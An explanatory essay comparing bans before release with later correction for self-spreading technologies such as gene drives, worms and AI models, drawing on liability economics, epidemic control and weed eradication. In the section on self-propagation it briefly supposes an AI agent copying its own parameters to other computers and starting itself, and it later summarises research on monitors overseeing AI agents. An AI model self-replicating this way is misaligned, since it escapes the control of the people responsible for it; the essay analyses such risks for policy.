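# Banning Self-Spreading Technologies Before Release or Correcting Them Afterwards

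## What does it mean to ban a technology first or to correct it later?

A company that loses control of an organism able to breed in the wild cannot recall it the way a carmaker can recall cars with a dangerous fault, because the organism has no registered owner and its numbers may grow while people search for it.

Some technologies keep spreading after they leave their makers' control. Governments have either banned such capabilities before anyone used them or allowed them and dealt with the harm later. This choice has come up for gene drives (genetic elements that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit), pathogens that laboratories make more dangerous, computer worms, autonomous weapons and AI models that people can copy.

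Car recalls illustrate what correction can achieve under good conditions. In the United States, a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must notify the regulator and the owners and repair the fault for free, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Even so, NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average repair rate of 65.8% for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for vehicles up to three years old, and it falls as cars age, change hands and stop going back to the dealer. Unrepaired cars endanger the people who drive them, but the defect does not spread to other cars.

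### The two regimes and the range between them

Prior prohibition forbids people to make, fund, test or deploy a capability before it is in use. Later correction is any control that acts after release, such as a software patch, a recall, a vaccine or other countermeasure, an eradication campaign, a lawsuit or a prosecution. Lawyers and economists call the two approaches *ex ante* and *ex post*. AI Now Institute's *Ex post* gives the example of drug companies that are liable for harm from medicines already on sale. Not every control in advance is a ban. In an example from The Regulatory Review, a government can tax polluters up front or hold them liable only once the damage is clear.

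Rules on a technology range from a ban on ever making it to a requirement to pay for any harm it causes, and they differ mainly in what has to happen before they take effect.

| Rule | What it does | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban | States promise one another not to develop, hold or use a capability | Nothing further, for the states that joined |
| Moratorium | Forbids an activity for a time, with or without stated conditions for ending the ban | Nothing further, until it lapses |
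| Funding ban | A government refuses to pay for the work, though private money may still do so | A request for money |
| Permit | A regulator allows a particular activity on conditions | An application |
| Phased release | A regulator allows a small trial, and wider use only if the trial goes well | Results from the earlier stage |
| Recall duty | The maker must find the copies and repair them or take them back | Discovery of a defect |
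| Liability | Injured people can claim money from whoever was responsible | Harm, and evidence of who caused it |
| Criminal law | The state punishes people for a forbidden act | An act, a suspect and a court with jurisdiction |

The distinction between banning a technology first and correcting it later is only approximate. Criminal law can punish mere possession, which works as a prior ban, or it can punish damage already done. Liability also works in advance, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, observed that economists had generally treated safety rules and liability as substitutes, and showed that under uncertainty a safety rule can correct the failings of negligence liability used alone.

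Several of these rules can apply to a single case. *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (Endres and Johnson, 2011) describes the case of StarLink, a genetically modified maize. The US Environmental Protection Agency allowed the developer, Aventis, to market the seed in 1998 and 1999 under a permit with several restrictions. In 2000 tests found the StarLink protein in human food. Manufacturers recalled products, the price of maize fell, and buyers began to demand tests of every shipment. The restrictions had failed to keep the maize out of food, but a federal court then used them as the standard for judging Aventis. It held that the company had a duty to follow them and had breached it, and it approved a $110 million settlement for farmers.

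A regulator can also require a means of correction to exist before it permits a release. *Gene Drives* (Warmbrod, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2020) advises governments to judge each gene drive case by case and to avoid a full moratorium on research. It also advises them to forbid any field release without a tested reversal drive, a second gene drive meant to undo the effects of the first.

### Four aims of control afterwards

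Controlling a technology "afterwards" can have any of four aims: stopping the spread so that no new copies appear, undoing the effects by removing existing copies and restoring what they changed, deterring the next careless or malicious release, and compensating the people who suffered losses from this one. A regime can achieve one of these aims and fail at another, as happened with a golf-course grass in Oregon.

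In the 1990s, Scotts and Monsanto began engineering creeping bentgrass to survive the weedkiller Roundup. With permission from the US Department of Agriculture, farmers planted 420 acres of it to produce seed in Jefferson County, Oregon, on a site the state had picked for its isolation. High Country News reported that two windstorms in August 2003 carried seed well beyond the control area, and that pollen fertilised ordinary bentgrass as far as 13 miles away. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, said she had warned the department that allowing such fields amounted to releasing the plant.

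The department's inspection service, APHIS, obtained a $500,000 penalty from Scotts in 2007, the largest the law allowed. APHIS's *Noncompliance History* lists the penalty and, in the same entry, the plant's "ongoing persistence in the environment". In 2010 landowners in Malheur County, on the other side of the state, found large mats of the grass in their irrigation ditches. It had spread from old seed fields across the river in Idaho. Roundup was the only herbicide approved for use near water, and the grass had been engineered to survive it. No one High Country News interviewed there expected to eradicate the plant. Under a 2015 agreement, Scotts promised not to sell the grass and to keep fighting it for three more years, after which the company no longer had to pay. Local people feared that they would then have to pay about $250,000 a year themselves.

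The authorities punished Scotts without stopping the spread, undoing it or securing lasting payment for the people who had to live with it. The deterrent effect is also doubtful, because APHIS had already penalised the company in 2004 for failing to report the escape and later alleged that it broke the conditions of another bentgrass trial in Idaho in 2005.

A contamination of American rice had nearly the opposite outcome. In 2006, traces of an unapproved variety from Bayer CropScience turned up in the commercial supply. Rice futures fell by almost 14%, and European shops took American rice off their shelves. APHIS could not establish how the variety had got in and took no enforcement action. Farmers did far better in court. According to Endres and Johnson, every verdict in the test cases found Bayer negligent, and several state juries added punitive damages. In 2011, Bayer agreed to pay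 up to $750 million while denying negligence (DW 2011). Farmers could claim for market losses with a form showing how many acres of rice they had planted, without tracing the stray grain to its source.

Stopping the spread is easiest when the copies are all in one place. In 2002, stray maize plants from a trial by ProdiGene, a company engineering maize to produce pharmaceuticals, were harvested with soybeans and ended up in a grain elevator holding 500,000 bushels. The Department of Agriculture halted the shipment and destroyed all of it, and ProdiGene agreed to reimburse the cost and pay a $250,000 penalty. This contained the maize and recovered the cost, but it did not deter another lapse. Inspectors later found stray maize flowering around the site of a trial that the company had run in 2004.

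### Self-propagation and proliferation

A technology is self-propagating if its copies make more copies without further effort by whoever released it. Proliferation means that a technology spreads because people choose to copy, buy or build it.

Gene drives, pathogens and worms copy themselves. A gene drive spreads through a wild population when its carriers breed, and a worm is malicious software that moves from machine to machine without a user's help. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once activated, but people have to build each one. AI models can be spread by people or copy themselves. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A model working as an agent could also copy its own parameters to other computers and start itself there, if it had access to them and enough skill to use that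 access.

To slow proliferation, a government has to change what people do, by threatening, paying or persuading them. Changing what people do may achieve little against a self-propagating technology. Even if everyone involved in the bentgrass trials had regretted them by September 2003, their regret would not have affected the seeds. The two kinds of spread can also combine. One farmer in Malheur County worried that trucks of hay would carry the grass over the mountains to the Willamette Valley, the centre of Oregon's grass-seed industry.

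Autonomous weapons are a useful comparison because they cannot copy themselves. As with self-spreading technologies, governments must decide whether to ban them before they are widely used, and controlling them later is hard once armies rely on them and rivals have learned to build them. With these weapons, that difficulty must come from human incentives and knowledge, which helps show how much of the problem with self-spreading technologies is due to replication.

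### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The same measure works for copies of a program or a gene. Suppose that each computer with a worm infects two others, so that R is 2. One infection leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and the tenth round brings 1,024 new ones. Now suppose that a patch blocks 60% of these onward infections. R falls to 0.8, and 1,000 infected machines infect 800 more, which infect 640, until the outbreak dies out after about 4,000 further infections. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without reaching every copy, as long as they keep R below 1, though the damage continues for some time after R falls below that level.

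Cars don't copy themselves, so their R is zero, and a recall that reaches only 65.8% of them is still worthwhile. If a weeding campaign removed 65.8% of a plant population that doubled every season, the population would exceed its original size within two seasons of the campaign's end.

The arithmetic also shows how a gene drive differs from an ordinary altered gene. In a stable population, each animal leaves an average of two offspring that survive to breed. An ordinary altered gene has a 50% chance of passing to each of them, so a carrier produces one new carrier on average. R is therefore 1, and the gene stays about as common as it was. With a gene drive, the chance can approach 100%, the figure Warmbrod and colleagues use in an example about ticks. At 100%, R is 2. Even if the drive reduces its carriers' surviving offspring by a quarter, R is 1.5 and the drive still spreads. Whether people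 can push R below 1 in practice also depends on how soon they notice the spread and how quickly they act.

### The five cases

Gene drives have mostly been controlled before release, through laboratory containment and permits for genetically modified organisms, but Warmbrod and colleagues found in 2020 that most countries had no framework designed for gene drives.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed part makes pathogens more dangerous. Here too, control has mostly come first, especially in the United States, where the government has used its power over research funding to pause some projects and review others.

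Computer worms have had later correction almost from the start, in the form of patches, clean-up tools and the prosecution of their authors.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, so armies may deploy them under the general laws of war and answer for unlawful use afterwards. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. Government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

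Updates, usage restrictions and lawsuits have mostly come after AI models reached the public, though developers and governments increasingly test the strongest models before release.

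## When does theory favour a ban before release?

A government has a reason to act before release when the people who might cause harm do not expect to pay for the harm afterwards. That reason supports safety rules and permits as well as bans. The case for a ban grows stronger when nobody could undo the release and when people could learn more about the technology by waiting.

### Shavell's four determinants

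The standard comparison of liability with regulation is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. Shavell argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works very well when none of these causes trouble. Suppose a firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is then P(x), and an accident causes harm h. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so its expected costs are x + P(x)h, which are also society's expected costs. The firm therefore chooses the level of care that minimises society's expected costs (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*), and a court only has to observe the harm.

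Knowledge, the first determinant, favours liability where private parties understand a risk better than officials do, because a firm that expects to pay damages will use what it knows. The developer of a self-propagating technology usually knows the technology best, but the harm may happen in places the developer has never studied. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in the AI industry. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and the customers often don't know about the weaknesses. Such gaps in developers' knowledge weaken the case for liability, but they don't make the regulator any better informed. Shavell's companion model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), found that a regulator's ignorance also leads to the wrong amount of care, and that combining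 liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one.

A firm's ability to pay damages matters more when its product can spread, because spread can multiply the harm while the firm's assets stay the same. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a firm with only $100 million to lose would save itself $0.5 million, so it will not buy it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing about AI in Noema, points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets larger. Lawmakers can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but if a release could spread without limit, no minimum is sure to be enough.

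An injurer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm. Shavell gives the usual remedy, which is to set damages at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will be held liable. If that probability is a quarter, damages should be four times the harm. The remedy fails when the injurer cannot pay the larger sum. A firm worth $50 million that causes $100 million of harm, with a one-in-four chance of a judgment against it, expects to pay $12.5 million, or an eighth of the harm, whatever multiple the court applies. The stray American rice could be traced to Bayer by its variety. AI harms will often be harder to trace. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, notes that they tend to be systemic, that litigants will struggle to prove what caused them, and that some are still only risks of future harm.

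Administrative cost is the determinant that most favours liability, because courts are needed only after harm occurs, while a regulator must pay inspectors even in years without harm. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs equal or exceed what victims receive, and a release that injures people in many countries could lead to a great many suits.

Shavell concluded that significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints, and a release that spreads without limit is such a hazard. The constraint could still be a safety standard rather than a ban. One argument for limiting the number of releases, perhaps to none, is that under the negligence rule an injurer pays only if a court finds that it was careless. A careful firm therefore has no reason under this rule to carry out a risky activity less often. If each of 100 independent releases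 has a 1% chance of disaster even with proper care, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A regulator who wants to act early has to know what to forbid. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

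*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of controlling a technology later to groups that have formed around it and want it to continue. This explanation fits technologies that spread by proliferation, but a self-propagating technology can become hard to control before anyone depends on it, as the Oregon bentgrass did.

The dilemma is not an argument for bans, since early ignorance is also the usual objection to them. Collingridge preferred technologies whose mistakes people could correct, a property he called corrigibility, and he wanted societies to keep several options open to avoid depending on any one. Genus and Stirling also find in his work a partial answer to early ignorance. Knowledge about a class of similar decisions, they suggest, may be enough to avoid a big mistake. A regulator who cannot predict what a new plant will do to a wetland may still know that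 it breeds, that its seeds travel and that nobody can collect them. A rule against releasing things that nobody can recover requires only knowledge of how they spread and whether anyone can recover them.

### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible decision deserves special caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that its owners could preserve or develop. They found that if people will learn more later, an irreversible act has a hidden disadvantage, because it prevents them from using what they learn. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. This irreversibility effect applies even to people who do not dislike risk.

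A small example shows its size. Suppose that a release is harmful with probability p. If it is benign, it yields 10 a year for two years. If it is harmful, it costs 200 when it is irreversible, or 20 when people can withdraw it after a year. Waiting for a year reveals which kind it is, and a benign release can then go ahead for the remaining year. With no interest rate, the expected values are:

- irreversible release now: 20(1 − p) − 200p
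- waiting for a year: 10(1 − p)
- reversible release now: 20(1 − p) − 20p

| Choice | p = 2% | p = 7% | p = 10% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release now | 15.6 | 4.6 | −2 | −68 |
| Wait a year and learn the answer | 9.8 | 9.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Reversible release now | 19.2 | 17.2 | 16 | 4 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 10%, irreversible release is worth −2, waiting is worth 9 and reversible release is worth 16. The irreversibility effect is easiest to see at p = 7%, where irreversible release is worth 4.6 and waiting is worth 9.3. An official who compared immediate release only with never releasing, which is worth zero, would approve it and miss the larger gain from waiting. Waiting beats irreversible release whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

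If the official learns nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble a year later with only one year of benefit left. Releasing then is worth 10(1 − p) − 200p, which is always less than releasing now. The official can also refuse permanently, which is worth zero, hence the zeros in the last row. Delay is therefore never the best choice. Immediate release is best when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, and permanent refusal is best above that. For risks between 4.8% and 9.1%, the case for a moratorium depends entirely on what people will learn while it lasts.

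In this example, the case for releasing now also depends heavily on whether withdrawal works. Suppose developers believe they can withdraw a harmful release but succeed only with probability r. At p = 10%, releasing now is worth −2 + 18r, which is better than waiting only if r is above 61%. Whether a technology meets that threshold depends on how fast it spreads and how soon people notice the harm.

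### Objections to waiting

Arguments for a ban before release often invoke the precautionary principle. In a well-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the harm from inaction can be irreversible too. If a mosquito gene drive would prevent malaria, the deaths that occur while regulators study it cannot be reversed. A principle that forbids every serious risk would therefore forbid both releasing the gene drive and delaying it.

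The objection is right about strong versions of the principle, and the example can account for it. Let b be the yearly benefit of a benign release, and H the damage from a harmful, irreversible one. Lives lost through delay count towards b. Waiting is better than release when the expected harm it avoids, pH, exceeds the expected benefit it gives up, (1 − p)b. If b rises from 10 to 50 while H stays at 200, the probability of harm needed to justify waiting rises from 4.8% to 20%. If H instead rises to 20,000 while b stays at 10, that probability falls to about 0.05%. Sunstein himself, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), accepted narrower forms of precaution for irreversible or catastrophic harms.

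The same arithmetic shows a weakness in precautionary reasoning, because when H has no upper limit, almost any value of p justifies a ban, even a made-up one. Advocates of a ban therefore need evidence of how the harm could happen and some estimate of how likely it is.

Another objection is that some facts can be learned only after release. A laboratory cage has no predators, weather or neighbouring populations, so a year of cage experiments may leave the main question open. If a year of waiting settles the matter only half the time, waiting is worth about 4.65 at p = 7%, almost the same as the 4.6 from immediate release, so less informative research would favour release. At p = 10%, however, any chance of learning makes waiting the best choice, because immediate release has a negative value.

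The usual reply is to learn from a phased release instead of waiting. In the example, a reversible release is better than waiting unless p is above one third, partly because the first year of release brings benefits as well as information. This argument fails if the first trial escapes, as the bentgrass did.

### Making liability act in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that liability need not come too late. Weil accepts that nobody could pay compensation after the worst AI disasters, and proposes punitive damages that "pull forward" the expected cost. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that points to a much larger risk, the court would charge the developer for having run the larger risk as well. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers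 to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of causing a related but minor accident. If punitive damages for the minor accident were $10 billion, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe. Since few firms could pay $10 billion, Weil adds compulsory insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk that combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that must cover damages this large has its own reason to inspect the developer before release.

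Shavell's analysis of insurance shows that if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, premiums reflect the risk and the firm takes the right amount of care. If they cannot, they will usually offer only partial cover, and firms take too little care. An insurer would know about as little as a regulator about a new kind of self-propagating technology. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance will not make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law also makes them liable.

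Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident as a warning. It also cannot sensibly hold the first laboratory in a race liable for harm that its rivals cause by hurrying to catch up. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He proposes setting higher damages for accidents whose prevention would do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court would need a good model of the catastrophe to do this.

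Weil and his critics also disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that it should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for the most advanced AI. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly. His case is most persuasive when small failures precede a large one and resemble it. A self-propagating technology may not fail in small ways first, because the first accident can be a single escape that keeps growing.

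### Acts that leave no time to react

A recent mathematical result gives prevention an even larger role. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model AI agents that take actions such as sending payments or changing code. Monitors check the agents at intervals and step in when they detect trouble. Some actions, such as a payment that nobody can recall, take effect instantly and cannot be reversed.

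The model treats these acts as random events that arrive at a constant rate Λ. The probability of at least one over a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). At a rate of 2% a year, the probability over five years is about 9.5%. More monitors, faster checks or greater powers to intervene would not change this probability. Removing the agents' ability to perform half of the dangerous acts would halve the rate and lower the five-year probability to about 4.9%. Nagaraj and Lee give the practical example of a trading desk that blocks oversized orders before they reach the exchange, because it cannot take back a completed trade.

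The proof is only a few lines long because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. They require that the act take no time and that its rate depend only on which actions are open to the agent, so nothing the monitors do can change that rate. This excludes cases with warning signs. If an agent behaved oddly for an hour before a disastrous payment, a monitor that noticed and shut it down would lower the risk. The paper's simulations cannot test whether monitors lower the risk, because they are designed to generate disasters independently of the monitors.

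According to Nagaraj and Lee, the result does not fully hold when an act takes time to become final, because monitors can then prevent part of the harm. The more that time exceeds the delay in detecting and reacting, the more harm they can prevent. Banks deliberately create such time when they hold a payment before settling it. Nagaraj and Lee count a built-in delay as prevention, because someone has to design it into the system beforehand. On that definition, prevention covers much more than bans, and the result also supports compulsory waiting periods. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) recommend a rule of this broader kind, listing the release of self-propagating code among the decisions that an AI system should never be able to carry out on its own authority.

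The impossibility result applies to the release of a self-propagating technology only if nothing people do afterwards could stop the spread. A gene drive, for example, needs many generations to spread through a population. If people can still contain it during the first few, the release is not yet irreversible, and monitoring can reduce the harm.

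## What decides whether something that spreads can still be stopped?

Epidemiologists, network researchers and biologists who study invasive species have each worked out when people can bring the reproduction number, R, below 1 and keep it there, and their answers are similar.

### Spread that nobody can see

Doctors may have no vaccine or treatment for a new disease, but they can isolate people who fall ill. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues asked when isolation is enough. They start from R0, the value of R before anyone has taken measures or become immune. They then estimate θ, the share of infections that come from people without symptoms, whether they fall ill later or never.

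If health workers isolated every ill person the moment symptoms appeared, only silent spread would remain, and R would fall from R0 to R0 × θ, where θ is the share of spread that is silent. The outbreak would die out only if that product were below 1. Suppose R0 is 3. If 10% of spread is silent, perfect isolation reduces R to 0.3, so 1,000 cases lead to 300 and then to 90. If 50% is silent, perfect isolation reduces R only to 1.5, so 1,000 cases lead to 1,500 and then to 2,250.

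Health workers miss some cases. If they isolate a fraction ε of people with symptoms, R becomes R0(1 − ε + εθ). With R0 at 3 and silent spread (θ) at 10%, isolating 90% of visible cases gives an R of 0.57, and isolating 75% gives 0.975, just below the threshold of 1. Delay has a similar effect. A patient who stays at home with a fever for two days before going to hospital can infect others during that time, so Fraser and colleagues also count those infections in θ.

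They estimated both quantities for four diseases from published studies. The last column below multiplies the two.

| Disease | R0 | Silent spread (θ) | R under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | under 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | under 20% | under 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30% to 50% | up to 10.5 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | 80% to 100% | 0.8 to 5 |

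SARS is the only one of the four that isolation alone would reliably end. Smallpox might also require contact tracing, finding and quarantining the people a patient may have infected. With tracing, the model predicts control even at the highest plausible R0. The upper figure for influenza comes from one outbreak in a boys' boarding school and is probably far too high for a whole country, but influenza would be hard to contain even at a much lower R0. If half of transmission is silent, isolation fails once R0 reaches 2, and people pass the virus on so quickly that tracers would struggle to keep up. HIV spreads slowly, and its R0 may be no higher than that of SARS, but people can transmit it for years before they fall ill.

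### SARS and COVID-19

The SARS epidemic that began in 2002 killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it, while COVID-19 killed millions and its virus still circulates. The two viruses are related, and early estimates of R0 for COVID-19, mostly between 2 and 3, were within the range for SARS.

SARS and COVID-19 differed greatly in how much they spread from people without symptoms. In SARS patients, the amount of virus peaked 5 to 10 days after symptoms began, so hospitals had time to isolate people before they became most infectious. With COVID-19, infectiousness peaked shortly before symptoms began. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* (Moghadas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2020) simulated the disease in a population of 10,000 with the age structure of New York City and an R0 of 2.5. In the simulation, people without symptoms caused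 51% of transmission if 17.9% of infected people never developed symptoms, and 54% if 30.8% never did.

Multiplying 2.5 by 51% gives about 1.3, so by Fraser's condition, isolating the sick would fail. In the simulation, more than 25% of the population caught the disease even when everyone with symptoms isolated immediately. To keep infections below 1% of the population, health workers also had to find and isolate 33% of the silent cases, or 42% under the higher estimate of how many infected people never fall ill.

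Contact tracing can find some silent cases. Bradshaw, Alley and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control*, compared ordinary tracing, which looks for people whom a patient may have infected, with tracing that also looks for whoever infected the patient. Tracers who find that earlier person can then follow other chains of infection that nobody had noticed. In the main scenario, with an R0 of 2.5, ordinary tracing lowered R by up to 0.24. Tracing in both directions, and asking about the six days before symptoms instead of two, lowered it by about 0.9. The best methods controlled nearly every simulated outbreak when R0 was 1.25 or less, but no method controlled even 10% of them when R0 was 3.25 or more.

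In *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023) modelled a country with too few tests. In their model, more spread before symptoms always made the disease harder to control, but sometimes the best use of the tests was still to concentrate them on people who were visibly ill, rather than to test more people without symptoms.

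To apply Fraser's condition, officials also have to measure the share of infections that are silent early in an outbreak, because that share changes once they act. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski, 2020) gives an example in which 10% of infections are silent at first. If patients then reach hospital in half the time, they infect fewer people while ill, and the silent share rises to 18% even though the number of silent infections per person has not changed. A high share late in an outbreak can therefore be a sign that isolation is working.

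### The race between growth and response

Something that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a delay of D days. If cases double every three days and the response starts after three weeks, the outbreak will have doubled seven times, to 128 times its original size. If the response starts after one week, the outbreak will be about five times its original size.

The doubling time depends on R0 and on the generation time, which is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Fraser and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the generation time by 0.69 and dividing by R0 − 1. With an R0 of 3 and a generation time of 10 days, cases double about every three and a half days. With the same R0 and a generation time of a year, they double about every four months. Isolation would have to block the same share of infections in both cases, but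 people would have far longer to organise it in the second.

Growth matters most when a response has limited capacity. Suppose a tracing team can handle 100 cases, and an outbreak starts from one case and doubles every three days. The outbreak will exceed the team's capacity after about 20 days. Hiring a second team of the same size would give responders only three more days, while noticing the outbreak a week earlier would give them seven.

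*Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on the experience of COVID-19, makes the same point about real outbreaks. Isolation and tracing may contain an outbreak while cases are few, but they become infeasible once cases exceed the capacity for testing or tracing. Masks and limits on gatherings depend less on the size of the outbreak, but they burden everyone. A late response may therefore still succeed, but the burden is much greater.

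Officials are also likely to underestimate how late they are. If patients reach hospital two weeks after infection and cases double every three days, the number of people being infected each day has grown about 25-fold since today's new patients were infected. Admissions will keep rising for a while even if every measure works immediately.

Starting early against an outbreak can matter more than choosing the best measure, according to simulations of measles, norovirus and influenza in *An approach to and web-based tool for infectious disease outbreak intervention analysis*. In most of the simulated measles outbreaks, however, none of the measures made much difference, no matter when they began.

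### Containing a worm in minutes

Computer worms can leave defenders only minutes to respond. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm modelled on Code-Red, which in 2001 had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. The researchers looked for defences that would limit the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95% of runs.

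The study compared two defences against a worm. With blacklisting, defenders block all traffic from each machine known to be infected. With filtering, they identify the worm's code and block it wherever it comes from. If every network took part, blacklisting worked only when defenders reacted within 20 minutes of each infection, while filtering worked if it began within two hours of the first infection.

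The 20-minute limit is Fraser's condition in another form. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine needed about 20 minutes on average to find a vulnerable one. If defenders blocked it sooner, it would infect fewer than one other machine on average, so R would be below 1. Filtering allows more time because it stops every copy at once, so it only has to start before the worm has spread too far. On the simulation's figures, the number of infected machines doubled about every 14 minutes. One infected machine would lead to about 420 in two hours, which is far enough below the 1% limit of 3,600 to leave some room for runs in which the worm spreads faster than average by chance.

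Faster worms leave defenders much less time. At 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10% allowed three minutes for blacklisting or 18 for filtering. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to begin within about two minutes. People cannot write and test a patch in that time, and during the Code-Red outbreak most owners took 16 days to fix their machines. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic containment would be fast enough.

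It also had to cover nearly all of the internet. When 75% of customer networks filtered their own traffic, the Code-Red-like worm could still infect more than 25% of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 20 largest internet providers limited the worm to a minority of vulnerable machines, and filtering by the 40 largest kept it below 5%. A few large providers contained the worm better than thousands of smaller networks because most traffic passes through them. They were close to being a chokepoint, a facility that every copy depends on and that people can use to stop it.

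Against a worm that made 100 attempts a second, the 100 largest providers could block 99.7% of the routes between networks and still not guarantee keeping infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. By a rough calculation, each infected machine would find more than 700 vulnerable ones in a day if nothing blocked it. If 0.3% of those attempts got through, it would still infect about two machines, so R would be above 1.

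### Eradicating invasive species

Weeds and insects usually spread over years, and researchers can study the results of real campaigns against them. In *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, Panetta and Timmins state that people must remove a weed faster than it increases, whatever its population density. This is the ecological counterpart of keeping R below 1. It is hard to achieve at low densities, because a crew that clears a dense stand quickly may spend weeks looking for a few scattered plants.

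The best-known figures come from California, where Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species for *When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (2002). Eradication was usually possible when the weed covered less than one hectare. Between one hectare and 1,000, a quarter to a third of attempts succeeded. Above 1,000 hectares, they considered success very unlikely with the resources that governments normally commit. A weed that doubled its area every year would grow from one hectare to 1,000 in about ten years, by which time eradication would have gone from usually possible to very unlikely.

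Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) looked at 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and organisms that cause plant disease in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, and found that 49% had succeeded. They tested whether success depended on the size of the infestation, the speed of the reaction, prior knowledge of the species, or whether the infestation was on an island. Only size had a clear effect. Local campaigns succeeded most often, while national ones succeeded 32% of the time.

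Surprisingly, speed made no clear difference, although delay matters a great deal in the other fields. One likely reason is that authorities had acted within a year in 74% of the campaigns, which left few slow responses to compare. Another is that when nobody knew when a species had arrived, the researchers counted from its first record. That measure leaves out the years in which the species spread unnoticed, whereas the size of the infestation reflects them.

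A larger study by the same group found some effect of timing. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) used methods better able to detect thresholds and combinations of factors to analyse 173 campaigns, of which 50.9% succeeded. Campaigns succeeded more often when they began within four years of someone noticing the problem and before the infestation passed a critical extent. They also succeeded more often in greenhouses and other man-made habitats, and where authorities banned the movement of plants and equipment that might carry the pest.

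These are correlations, and authorities may have started sooner on the cases that looked easiest. Both studies also counted unfinished campaigns as failures. Neither could test the effect of money or public support, because managers had seldom recorded them.

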